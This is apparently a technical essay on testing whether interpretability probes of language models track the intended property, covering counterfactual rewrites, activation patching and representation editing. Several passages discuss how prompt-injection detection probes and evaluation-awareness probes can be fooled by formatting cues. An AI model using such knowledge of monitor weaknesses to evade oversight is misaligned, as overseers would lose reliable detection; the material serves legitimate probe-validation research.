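The first step is the hardest, because a researcher can easily overlook a cue. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) lists properties that a supposed truth probe might have learned instead of truth, such as being true and containing no negation, being true and written in the style of Wikipedia, and being true or asserted in textbooks. All of these fit typical training data about as well as truth does. Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that anyone can rule out every property on the list, because the statements that would distinguish truth from these properties are often hard to label with confidence.

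An easy way to test whether cues could explain a probe's score is to predict the labels from the cues alone. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, did this for probes that detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an AI agent will read, such as a web page. They reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 on the standard evaluation using only text lengths and the position in the conversation. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, similarly found that classifiers using short sequences of words did about as well as probes at spotting malicious requests. Results like these don't prove that the probes rely on the same cues, but a high score on that data is no evidence that they don't.

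Rewritten inputs can show what a probe responds to. When Kale and Vishwanath removed the injection from a conversation and kept the rest, standard probes on six open models still raised an alarm 41 to 80 percent of the time. With harmless text formatted like an injection, the probes raised an alarm 92 to 98 percent of the time. Neither input contains an injection, but the second keeps the formatting, which is evidently part of what the probes had learned. A flip rate is therefore hard to interpret without a list of what the rewrite left unchanged.

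Controls matter because some flawed probes change their reading whenever the property changes. Suppose a probe correctly returns "true" for "Paris is in France". The table shows how the readings of a genuine truth probe and two flawed ones would respond to three rewrites of that sentence.

| Rewrite | Truth | Truth probe | Probe for the absence of "not" | Probe for whether city and country match |
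|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in Spain" | changes | changes | stays | changes |
| "Paris is not in France" | changes | changes | changes | stays |
| "Paris is not in Spain" | stays | stays | changes | changes |

Each flawed probe passes one of the two sensitivity tests, so a researcher who used only one kind of rewrite could easily pick a flawed probe. Both flawed probes fail the control in the last row. Strictly, a control tests adherence rather than sensitivity, but it also helps explain why the reading changed in the other rows.

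### Truth probes and negation

Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments included probes similar to both of these flawed ones. They applied a method from Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, who had fitted small neural networks as probes on true and false statements about animals, cities, companies and other topics. Levinstein and Herrmann tested three layers near the end of LLaMA 30b, a language model from Meta. Probes fitted on the other topics classified 81 to 83 percent of statements about science correctly. When they negated the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent. For statements about companies, it fell from 72–77 percent to 43–56 percent. About half the negated statements were true, so five of the six probes did worse than guessing.

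A probe that ignored "not" would misread a negated statement exactly when it had read the original correctly, so it would have scored about 18 percent on the negated science statements. The actual probes were between that and a truth probe. We can only calculate a range for their flip rate from two separate accuracies. At the last layer, the probe's accuracy was 82.6 percent on the original statements and 40.8 percent on the negated ones. If the first figure also holds for the particular statements that were negated, the probe got both versions right in at least 23.4 percent of pairs (82.6 + 40.8 − 100) and at most 40.8 percent. Dividing by 82.6 gives a flip rate between 28 and 49 percent. Recording results pair by pair would give the exact rate.

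More training data helped only a little. Levinstein and Herrmann trained new probes on all the affirmative statements, including those whose negations they would test, plus 550 negated statements about companies. These probes correctly classified 53 to 60 percent of the negated science statements.

They found the opposite fault in contrast-consistent search, a method from Collin Burns and colleagues that fits a probe without using truth labels. It takes a statement and its negation and looks for a probe whose probabilities for the two add up to about 1 and are far apart. A probe can meet this requirement by tracking either truth or the absence of "not". At the last layer of LLaMA 30b, one such probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035, although about half of each were true, and its accuracy was 55 percent. If negation had been the only rewrite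 tested, this probe would have had a nearly perfect flip rate.

Several groups have since tried to explain why probes fitted on affirmative statements fail on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, approximate an activation h as

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction t_G points from false to true in both kinds of statement. The direction t_P does so only in affirmative statements and points the other way in negated ones, so it behaves like the probe for whether city and country match. For a probe with weights w whose higher scores mean "true", the score of a true statement exceeds that of a false one on the same topic by

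2(w·t_G + p w·t_P)

In affirmative statements, p is +1, so the probe works well as long as the sum of the two products is large enough. In negated statements, the second product is subtracted from the first. If the second is larger, the difference is negative and the probe ranks these statements backwards. Fitting on both kinds of statement lets a researcher isolate t_G. Bürger and colleagues' classifier was fitted this way and distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

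The balance between the two directions depends on the layer. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) fitted probes on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" at each of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The probes were nearly perfect on such statements from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements above true ones. Performance on negated statements recovered in the middle layers. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38 percent of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about a third, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P.

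Commenters on *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, a forum version of Levinstein and Herrmann's paper, objected that late layers were a poor place to look for truth and middle layers would probably work better. That may be part of the explanation, but Poulis and colleagues' probes still transferred to negated statements at layer 25 of 32, which is fairly late, though earlier than the layers Levinstein and Herrmann used.

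In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the failure to the network. They fitted probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics with Llama-2-7B and succeeded on all six with the much more capable Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The trend is suggestive, but Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which only requires a probe to do better than chance. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B only at layer 12, where t_P and t_G are about equally strong, so some of what they attribute to the model may come from the choice of layer.

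Anyone who relied on the original probes to judge a negated statement would have been misled, whether the cause was the probe, the layer or the network. A probe fitted on both affirmative and negated statements needs its own sensitivity test, with rewrites that its training data did not cover.

### Ways of producing the rewrites

The simplest way to make many pairs is to use a template, such as "The city of ___ is in ___", and change only what goes in the blanks, which gives the researcher very close control over the differences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a probe, built from 16 pairs of prompts, that detects whether a prompt comes from a test. Both prompts in a pair set the same task and match in style, length and topic, but one reads like a user asking for help and the other explicitly refers to something like a benchmark. The paper concludes that the probe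 is unlikely to capture unrelated features, but a probe that recognised only words like "benchmark" would separate these pairs just as well.

The wording of prompts can greatly change a probe's direction. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways of presenting a prompt as a test and six ways of presenting it as ordinary use, then wrapped identical tasks in all of them. Pairing each test wording with each ordinary-use wording gave 36 combinations. For each combination, Noël took the difference between the average activations for the two wordings as the probe direction. Noël then compared these directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions from the same combination but different tasks had a similarity of 0.9995, while directions from different combinations had an average similarity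 of 0.37. The wording also determined whether larger versions of a model appeared more aware of being tested than smaller ones, or less aware.

Noël was building new directions rather than testing a frozen probe, but the same lesson applies. A thousand pairs from one template vary the task but not the wording. It is better to use several templates and report a flip rate for each, because an average could hide a template on which the probe always fails.

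Another approach is to rewrite naturally occurring sentences according to their grammar. Amini, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) did this in Spanish in *Naturalistic Causal Probing for Morpho-Syntax*. For example, making the programmer feminine in "El programador talentoso escribió el código" ("The talented programmer wrote the code") gives "La programadora talentosa escribió el código". The article and adjective change along with the noun, but the "el" before "código" must stay. Their algorithm finds which words to change from the sentence's dependency tree, which records which words depend on which. The resulting sentences are more varied than those made from templates. Some are odd, such as "El hombre dio a luz a 6 bebés" ("The man gave birth to 6 babies"), but these are useful because they separate the noun's grammatical gender from the meaning of the rest of the sentence.

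This method also produces more mistakes. A native speaker judged only 73 of 100 sampled rewrites correct. Faulty rewrites can distort a flip rate considerably. Suppose the reading changes in 70 percent of pairs, and 27 percent of the rewrites are faulty. The flip rate on the correct rewrites is 59 percent if the reading changed for all the faulty ones, and 96 percent if it changed for none of them. People can correct for this by checking the rewrites and discarding the faulty ones before anyone sees the probe's readings.

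Amini and colleagues used their sentences to test probes that predict a noun's gender from the activations of three language models. Some probes read the activation at the noun, and others read it at a position that summarises the whole sentence. The second group was more than 90 percent accurate on the original sentences, but its accuracy fell to about 60 percent when the test data also included the counterfactual sentences.

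An overall accuracy of 60 percent is lower than it sounds. If each sentence appears once in each gender, a probe that never changes its reading gets exactly one of the two versions right and scores 50 percent, however accurate it was on the originals. With 90 percent accuracy on the originals and 60 percent overall, the probe got both versions right in only 20 to 30 percent of pairs, which gives a flip rate between about 22 and 33 percent. The base rate also inflated the accuracy on the originals. In the larger of the two collections of sentences, masculine nouns outnumbered feminine ones by about five to one, so a probe that always returned "masculine" would have been right about 84 percent of the time.

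Amini and colleagues also trained probes on data that included the counterfactual sentences. These probes did considerably better on the same test, but still much worse than the original probes had done on the original sentences. The activations at the summary position therefore contain some information about gender, but much less than the first result suggested.

Language models can make changes that no grammatical rule covers, such as turning a customer's complaint into praise, but they tend to change other things too. *RATE* (2024) examines this problem for reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. Reading the rewrites is a good way to check that the intended attribute has changed, but less effective at catching unintended edits to grammar or tone. *RATE* therefore has the language model rewrite each text a second time to reverse the change. If the first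 rewrite had changed only the intended attribute, the scores of the twice-rewritten texts should have matched the original distribution, but they did not.

The same check works for probes. If the language model rewrites a false statement to make it true, then rewrites it again to make it false, the frozen probe should give the first and last versions the same reading. If it doesn't, something about the rewriting is affecting the reading. It is also fairer to compare the once-rewritten version with the twice-rewritten one than with the original, because the language model has written both.

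### A worked example: evaluation context and benchmark format

AI developers worry that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, so several groups have fitted probes to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. They usually take the test prompts from public benchmarks and the ordinary ones from chat logs. Benchmark questions have rigid layouts, such as multiple choice, and chat messages usually don't, so a probe could do very well by recognising the layout. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated the two by collecting prompts for every combination of context and format:

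| | Evaluation | Deployment (ordinary use) |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark format** | Questions from the benchmarks MMLU, ARC and GSM8K | Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
| **Casual format** | Opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of reasoning about conversations | Opening requests from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats |

Devbunova first trained an ordinary probe to distinguish the benchmark questions from the casual chat requests, using activations at the last token of each prompt in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Length was an obvious cue, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chat requests 113. Devbunova therefore sampled chat requests to match the benchmark questions in length, leaving 1,076 prompts of each kind. The probe was then frozen and tested on the two sets it had not seen. Devbunova also trained a second probe on all four sets,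 so that format no longer predicted context. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as "evaluation" at layer 24.

| Probe | Benchmark evaluation | Casual evaluation | Casual deployment | Benchmark-formatted deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| Fitted on all four sets | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The rewritten chat requests are a control because rewriting changes their format but not their context. The ordinary probe called 94.5 percent of them "evaluation", but none of the casual requests. The sets also give a rough flip rate in each direction, although the prompts are not matched pairs. In the benchmark format, changing the context from evaluation to deployment flips the reading to "deployment" for only 5.5 percent of prompts. In the casual format, changing the context from deployment to evaluation never flips the reading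 to "evaluation". The results were almost the same at the other layers.

In a further control, the chat requests were rewritten in a formal, impersonal tone but kept their free-form layout. The ordinary probe classified almost none of them as "evaluation", so it was responding to the layout rather than the tone.

DeepSeek-V3, a language model, wrote the rewrites, and some of its early versions included a filled-in answer field or part of a solution. With this leaked material, the ordinary probe classified 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice rewrites as "evaluation". After Devbunova removed it, the figure rose to 94 or 95 percent. The leak had hidden a large part of a real failure, although people tend to expect such artefacts to create false failures. The probe reads the last token, so text near the end of a prompt may have an especially strong effect, though Devbunova didn't test that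 explanation.

The second probe's success is harder to interpret. Something other than format clearly separates the evaluation prompts from the deployment prompts, but it may not be context. All the deployment prompts began as ShareGPT requests, while the evaluation prompts came from other collections, so the probe could have learned to recognise the sources. Its test prompts came from the same four sets as its training data, so the test wouldn't have revealed this. Devbunova also describes the casual evaluation set as a proxy. It contains only the first line of each dialogue, which is not obviously a test without the question that originally followed it. These lines were also shorter than the other prompts.

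Another of Devbunova's results adds to this doubt. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two benchmarks that test how models respond to harmful requests, as "evaluation". Devbunova concludes that such probes are not general-purpose safety monitors. We would also expect this result if the second probe had learned to recognise particular collections of prompts rather than tests in general.

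Kale and Vishwanath's injection probes improved similarly when the researchers added harmless look-alikes and injection-free conversations to the training data. In applications that the training data covered, false alarms fell to between 3 and 16 percent on the look-alikes and between 4 and 27 percent on the injection-free conversations. In new applications, false alarms stayed low, but how well the probes detected attacks depended on the model and on how the researchers set the threshold. This was a harder test than the one used on Devbunova's second probe, because none of the training data came from the new applications.

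### Properties that cannot vary alone

Some properties can't change unless something else does. Amini and colleagues restricted their gender experiments to nouns for people and animals because the gender of other Spanish nouns is fixed. "Puente" ("bridge") is always masculine, so we can't ordinarily say what the network would have computed if it had been feminine. This violates what statisticians call positivity, the requirement that each value of the property be possible given everything the researcher wants to hold fixed. We could replace "puente" with a feminine noun, but that would also change the word and its meaning, so a probe that had memorised the gender of each noun would pass the test.

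In such cases, a researcher can at best vary the accompanying features so widely that none of them predicts the property, and test the probe on nouns outside its training data. This gives weaker evidence about any one reading, because it compares "puente" with other words rather than with a feminine version of itself.

Even when the property can vary in principle, some inputs may be hard to rewrite. Devbunova first sorted the chat requests by the kind of reasoning they required and rewrote only those that suited a benchmark format. The 94.5 percent figure therefore doesn't cover requests that could not sensibly be rewritten as exam questions.

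Counterfactual inputs are harder to design for evaluation context than for truth. If a benchmark question and a user's request are word for word identical, the network computes identical activations for them, and any probe would give both the same reading. A prompt's origin can therefore affect the reading only through traces in the text, and the researcher has to decide which traces help make a prompt a test and which merely accompany tests. A sentence announcing that a grader will score the answer probably helps make the prompt a test. Multiple-choice layout seems merely to accompany tests, since students often paste such questions into a chatbot, but someone could reasonably disagree. Truth is easier because the facts about Paris determine which statements about it are true, however they are written.

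### When the network does not register the change

Rewriting a prompt helps test a claim about the network's state only if the rewrite changes that state. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) had open models classify Devbunova's prompts. The best of 32 runs reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model Devbunova had probed, scored 0.491, about chance. Its answers depended mostly on the prompt's format. So when Devbunova's ordinary probe labelled a rewritten chat request "evaluation", the label was incorrect about the request's source but may well have matched how the network classified it.

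A researcher testing a claim about the network's state should therefore ask the network about both versions to check whether the change registered, although its answers may not reflect its state. On another dataset, Nayan and colleagues found prompt rewrites that lowered the accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers from 57.5 to 33.8 percent, while a probe fitted on the original prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. Perhaps the network still represented the distinction but its answers no longer reflected it. However, Noël found that surface form alone largely separates the two classes in that dataset, so the probe may have been reading that instead.

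A researcher testing whether a probe's reading follows the world should keep every valid pair, including those where the network's state doesn't change. Suppose a truth probe correctly returns "false" for 200 statements that the network also represents as false, and the researcher rewrites each one to make it true. The network's answers change in 150 pairs. The probe's reading changes in 140 of those and in 10 of the other 50, so its flip rate is 150 out of 200, or 75 percent. If the answers reflect the network's state, the flip rate for pairs where that state changed is 140 out of 150, or about 93 percent. The other 50 pairs then serve as controls, because the state stayed the same, and the reading correctly stays the same in 40 of them.

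## Testing sensitivity with activation patching

When a researcher rewrites a statement, the network may not register the change. Activation patching partly avoids this problem by altering the network's internal state directly. The researcher copies some of the activations from a run on one input into a run on another, lets the network compute everything that depends on them, and checks whether the probe's reading changes. The second input's text stays the same, so any change in the reading must come from the copied activations.

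### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the technique with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". They copy activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run and see whether the model's answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". A test of a probe can follow similar steps:

1. Choose a source input and a target input that differ in the property and in as little else as possible.
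2. Run the network on both, save the source's activations, and record the frozen probe's reading for each input.
3. Choose a patch site, meaning the layer, the token positions and the part of the activation to copy. It must come before the place where the probe reads.
4. Run the target input again, overwrite the patch site with the source's activations, and let the network compute the rest.
5. Record the frozen probe's reading in this patched run and compare it with the reading in the ordinary target run.

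Suppose the target is "The city of Paris is in France.", the source is "The city of Paris is in Spain.", and a truth probe reads the activation at the full stop in layer 20. The researcher patches the word "France" in layer 10. This leaves the full stop's activation in layer 10 unchanged, but from layer 11 onward, information from the patched word can reach the full stop. If the reading changes from "true" to "false", that information has reached the probe in a form the probe responds to.

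The main result here has to be the probe's reading, because sensitivity concerns what the probe's user would have believed. Most patching studies measure the network's answer instead. For example, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) compares two measures, the probability of the correct answer and the difference between two answers' logits (the scores a model computes before converting them into probabilities), and finds that the choice affects which tokens seem to matter. The network's answer is still worth recording as a separate check.

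The probe's score shows how far a patch moved the reading, including when it didn't cross the threshold. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, scales the effect of a patch by the gap between the two unpatched runs. We can do the same with the probe's score s:

ρ = (s_patched − s_target) / (s_source − s_target)

A ρ of 0 means the patch left the score unchanged, and a ρ of 1 means it moved the score all the way to the source's. If the target scores −0.8, the source 1.5 and the patched run 0.9, then ρ is 1.7/2.3, or about 0.74. With a threshold of 0, the reading changes. If the patched run scores −0.1 instead, ρ is about 0.30 and the reading stays the same. Pairs whose unpatched scores are almost equal should be left out, because dividing by a tiny gap gives meaningless values.

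Patching is best suited to testing claims about the network's state. In the patched run, the input still contains the true statement that Paris is in France, so a reading of "false" would be wrong about the world, but it could be right about the network's state if the patch has made the network represent the statement as false. Someone who uses a probe to learn about the world should therefore rely mainly on rewritten inputs.

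A patch carries over everything that differs between the two inputs at the patch site. Heimersheim and Nanda note that patching in activations from the Italian prompt "Il Colosseo è dentro" would show where a model stores the language, while activations from the Louvre prompt show where it stores the landmark. The test therefore needs controls in which the source has the same property as the target but differs in some other way. For the Paris example, a good control source is "The city of Madrid is in Spain.", which is also true. Patching in the activation at "Spain" from that run changes the country in the same way, but the activation comes from a statement that the network should represent as true.

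This control can be hard to interpret. In an early layer, the activation at "Spain" may represent little more than the country, so the network will combine it with "Paris" and may well represent the result as false. In a later layer, the activation may already reflect whether the city and country match, so the two sources should have opposite effects. Comparing their effects across layers helps show whether a patch transfers information about the word or about whether the statement is true.

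Patching in both directions is also worthwhile, because a patch can fail in one direction even when the probe is perfect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of a component that is active only if two others, A and B, are both active. Copying an inactive A into a run where both were active switches the component off, but copying an active A into a run where both were inactive does nothing, because B is still inactive. A network might similarly represent a statement as true only if several checks succeed. One patch could then change the probe's reading from "true" to "false" while the reverse patch left it at "false".

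### Why the patch site matters

A tempting shortcut is to patch at the exact place where the probe reads, along the probe's own direction. This always works, so it tests nothing. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, give the formula for patching along one direction. If v is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

h′ = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target) v

This replaces the target's component along v with the source's and leaves the rest alone. Now let v be the probe's direction, w/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Since w·v = ‖w‖,

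w·h′ = w·h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)‖w‖
= w·h_target + w·h_source − w·h_target
= w·h_source

Adding b to both sides shows that the patched score equals the source's score. The proof doesn't depend on how the researcher chose w, so it also holds for a probe with random weights.

The small probe from the first section, with w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, illustrates this. The source activation (1.2, 0.4) scores 1.5 and the target activation (0.3, 0.9) scores −0.8. Patching the target along w gives (1.22, 0.44), which scores 2.44 − 0.44 − 0.5 = 1.5.

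Emneby and colleagues' experiments show that such a change may have little effect on the network's output. They fitted probes that estimate a person's birth year from the layer 8 activation at the end of the person's name in Llama-2-7B. They then swapped the component along each probe's direction between people born in different decades and measured how far the model's answer was from the source person's decade. For a probe fitted by ordinary least squares, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no patch. By the proof above, the same swap changed that probe's estimate to exactly its estimate for the source person.

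How the researchers fitted the probe made a large difference. Ordinary least squares divides each direction's covariance with birth year by the direction's variance, so it can give a large weight to a direction in which activations hardly vary. Ridge regression penalises large weights, which adds a constant to the divisor. With a suitable penalty, swapping along the ridge probe's direction reduced the error to 7.1. The researchers chose the penalty by its effect on the answer, so this is not an independent test of the ridge probe. Finding that the network doesn't use a direction doesn't prove that readings along it are insensitive, but it does show that changing a probe's score is not evidence of having changed what the network represents.

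Patching the whole activation at the probe's site is also uninformative, because then h′ = h_source and the probe gives the same reading as it would on the source input. The same happens if the researcher replaces the activations at every token position in an earlier layer, because the network computes everything afterwards from the source's activations. An informative patch has to leave some of the target's state in place upstream of the probe, so that the network must combine it with the source's.

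A patch can also fail because of where it is applied. In a model where information flows only forward through the text, patching a token after the probe's position can't affect the reading. Patching a layer above the probe's can't affect it either.

Even an earlier layer can be too close. In most language models, each layer adds an update to the activation from the layer before. If the probe reads layer 20 and the researcher patches along w at the same token in layer 19, then

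w·h₂₀ = w·h₁₉ + w·u

where u is layer 20's update. The patch sets the first term to the source's value by construction, and only the second can respond. A random direction provides a useful baseline: patch along it in layer 19, read along it in layer 20, and see how far its score moves. It is usually better still to patch a different token, since information can't move between tokens by simple addition and the network has to carry it across.

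A patch may also miss the information because it has not yet reached the patched location or has already moved elsewhere. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) reports an example from BigToM, a set of stories that test whether models can track what characters believe. The experiment copied activations between stories in which a character had a true belief and stories in which the belief was false. Patching the sentence about what the character could see changed the model's answer as predicted only in layers up to 17, and patching the question that followed did so only after layer 26. Patching both together worked in every layer.

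Someone who patched only the question in layer 20 would have found no effect and might have blamed the probe. *PatchLens* (2026), a guide for non-experts, takes an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere. *From Approximation to Emergence* says only that a failed patch doesn't prove the patched variable irrelevant. The second view is safer, partly because a network may hold redundant copies of the information or compensate for the patch. A researcher should try several sites before counting a failure against the probe's reading, and should use separate pairs for choosing the site and for measuring the flip rate. Otherwise the researcher may choose a site where the probe did well by chance.

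Suppose the probe reads 200 new target statements correctly. Patching from sources with the opposite property changes the reading in 150 of them, a patched flip rate of 75 percent. Patching from control sources with the same property changes it in 12, or 6 percent. The gap between these two rates is better evidence of sensitivity than the patched flip rate alone, because a probe that responded to any disturbance could also reach 75 percent.

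### Patching a subspace and learning which one

A property may occupy several directions at once, which together span a subspace. Let R be a rotation of the activation space, and let D be a matrix with ones on the diagonal for the rotated coordinates to copy and zeros everywhere else. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The patched activation is then

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)R h_target + D R h_source]

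The formula rotates both activations, takes the selected coordinates from the source and the others from the target, then rotates the result back. If D selects a single coordinate, the formula reduces to the one for a single direction. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly more general version in which any invertible linear map can replace R. It also shows that such patches can create off-distribution states, which the network would not produce on ordinary inputs.

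*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a tiny network to show why the rotation matters. The network receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should return "true" only if both are 1. It rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, adds the two resulting numbers and subtracts 1.8. If the total is positive, it returns "true". The rotation turns the inputs (0, 1) into the activation (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) into (0.60, 1.28).

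Suppose we want to change only the first input of (0, 1) to 1, using (1, 1) as the source. Copying the first entry of the activation gives (0.60, 0.94) and a total of −0.26, so the network wrongly returns "false" because that entry mixes both inputs. If we instead undo the rotation, copy the first coordinate and rotate back, we get (0.60, 1.28) and a total of 0.08, so the network correctly returns "true".

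In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Geiger and colleagues' method, distributed alignment search, learns it:

1. Write down a simple hypothesis about how the network does its task, including the variable to change.
2. For each source and target pair, work out what the hypothesis predicts the network will answer if that variable takes the source's value.
3. Choose a layer and a number of dimensions, start with some rotation, patch the selected coordinates and compare the network's answer with the prediction.
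4. Adjust the rotation by gradient descent to reduce the mismatch, keeping the network's weights fixed, and repeat.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of patches after which the network answers as predicted. A later version, Boundless DAS, also learns how many dimensions to copy. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced it and applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

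Geiger and colleagues reached 100 percent accuracy on two tasks, but one result was misleading. For that task, they had fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". Their search found a subspace that seemed to represent whether the first word entailed the second. A second search inside that subspace split it almost perfectly into one part for each word's identity, so swapping the whole subspace had swapped the words' identities. A probe that had only memorised pairs of words could pass a sensitivity test based on this subspace.

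They also tried the method on untrained networks that performed at chance. It found nothing in small networks, but when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input, it found directions that changed the answers as the hypothesis predicted. A large space contains many accidental structures that the search can exploit. Measuring success on new pairs is therefore important, but the accuracies that Geiger and colleagues report in their main experiments come from the pairs used for the search.

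To test a probe, a researcher can learn the subspace at an earlier site from the network's answers, fix the rotation, patch new pairs and record the frozen probe's readings. Training the rotation on the probe's readings instead would be a mistake, because gradient descent has thousands of dimensions to search and can probably find some way to move almost any probe, so success would be nearly guaranteed. However, learning from answers can only find information the network uses in answering.

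### Editing a property without a source run

Other methods change an activation without copying anything from another input. Most of them use a probe to decide what to change. (This editing probe must be different from the probe under test, or at least work at a different site, because otherwise the proof about the probe's own site applies again.)

Some methods try to remove the property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) fits a linear classifier with weights w, then deletes the activation's component along w:

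h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

It then fits another classifier to what is left, deletes that component too, and continues until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the more common class. RLACE looks for the directions to delete using two algorithms with opposing goals. One chooses a subspace to remove, and the other looks for a linear classifier that can still recover the property.

Other methods set the property to its opposite. AlterRep starts with INLP's classifiers, but adds the deleted components back with signs chosen to put the activation on the other side of each classifier's boundary. Gradient methods fit a non-linear editing probe and change the activation to push that probe's output towards the opposite value. FGSM does this in one step, changing every entry by the same small amount ε, up or down. PGD takes many smaller steps and keeps every entry within ε of its starting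 value. AutoAttack combines several such procedures.

For w = (2, −1) and the activation h = (1.2, 0.4), w·h is 2. Removing the component of h along w gives h′ = (0.4, 0.8), for which w·h′ is 0. Reversing that component at full strength instead gives h′ = (−0.4, 1.2), for which w·h′ is −2.

Removal is poorly suited to testing sensitivity. Sensitivity concerns what the probe would have returned if the property had been different, but removal is meant to leave a state with no value of the property. A probe with a fixed threshold still returns a reading for that state. In the small example, every activation erased in this way scores 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 and is read as "true", so a change from "false" to "true" would be due to the constant b. Methods that set the property to its opposite value match the sensitivity condition more closely.

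The closest published experiment to the test proposed here uses an even simpler edit and measures the probe's readings instead of the model's answers. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) gave Llama2-13b science questions made up of one or more premises followed by a hypothesis. For example, a premise that New York is in the northern hemisphere came before a hypothesis about when its days are shortest. They found a direction that separates true statements from false ones and moved the premises' activations backwards along it in layers 8 to 14. They then used the same direction to read the probability that the hypothesis was true.

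The probability fell for hypotheses that followed from the premises and rose for those that contradicted them. If the network had merely copied the edit from the premises to the hypothesis, both probabilities should have fallen. The opposite shifts suggest, more strongly than a single shift would have, that the network used the direction in drawing the inference.

The effect was small, though. The largest change was about ten percentage points, enough to flip only readings that were already near the threshold. In Llama2-7b, a smaller model, one probe's average probability for hypotheses that followed from the premises fell from 92 to 60 percent when the premises were reworded from "correct" to "incorrect". The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that the edit captured only part of the effect of the rewording.

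### How reliable are the edits?

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared six editing methods on BERT. The task was to fill the gap in sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door" with "locks" or "lock". The target property was the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), which determines the verb form. The other property was the number of the noun just before the gap ("keys"), which should have no effect on the verb.

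They used 40 percent of a large collection of Wikipedia sentences to fit the editing probes, another 40 percent to fit separate validation probes, and the remaining 20 percent to test the edits. They selected the validation probes' training sentences so that the subject's number was independent of the other noun's. Otherwise a validation probe for the subject might have picked up clues from the other noun. In the final layer, the validation probes were 99.4 percent accurate for the subject and 88.4 percent for the other noun.

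An edit should change the target property fully and leave other properties alone. Canby and colleagues call these qualities completeness and selectivity (unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's selectivity), and measure both with total variation distance. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a property with two values, it is the absolute difference in the probability of either value.

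For an edit that sets the opposite value,

completeness = 1 − distance(validation probe's probabilities after the edit, certainty of the new value)

If the edit should make the subject plural and the validation probe then gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the edit should instead remove the information, the ideal is an even split between the values. With two values, completeness is then 1 minus twice the distance between either value's probability and 0.5, so a probability of 0.9 for either value gives a completeness of 0.2.

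For the other property,

selectivity = 1 − distance(probabilities before, probabilities after) / m

where m is the largest change that was possible. If the validation probe gave "keys" a probability of 0.8 of being plural before the edit and 0.6 after it, the distance is 0.2, m is 0.8, and selectivity is 0.75.

The overall score, reliability, is the harmonic mean of the two:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

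If completeness is 0.9 and selectivity is 0.6, reliability is their harmonic mean, 1.08/1.5 = 0.72. The ordinary average would be 0.75, but the harmonic mean is much lower than the average when the two scores are far apart. For example, leaving an activation unchanged gives perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so the ordinary average would be about 0.5 while reliability would be close to zero.

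The table shows the final-layer results, with each method at its most reliable setting.

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | set the opposite | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | set the opposite | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | set the opposite | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | set the opposite | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | remove | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
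| RLACE | remove | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

Canby and colleagues draw four conclusions:

- No method was reliable in every layer.
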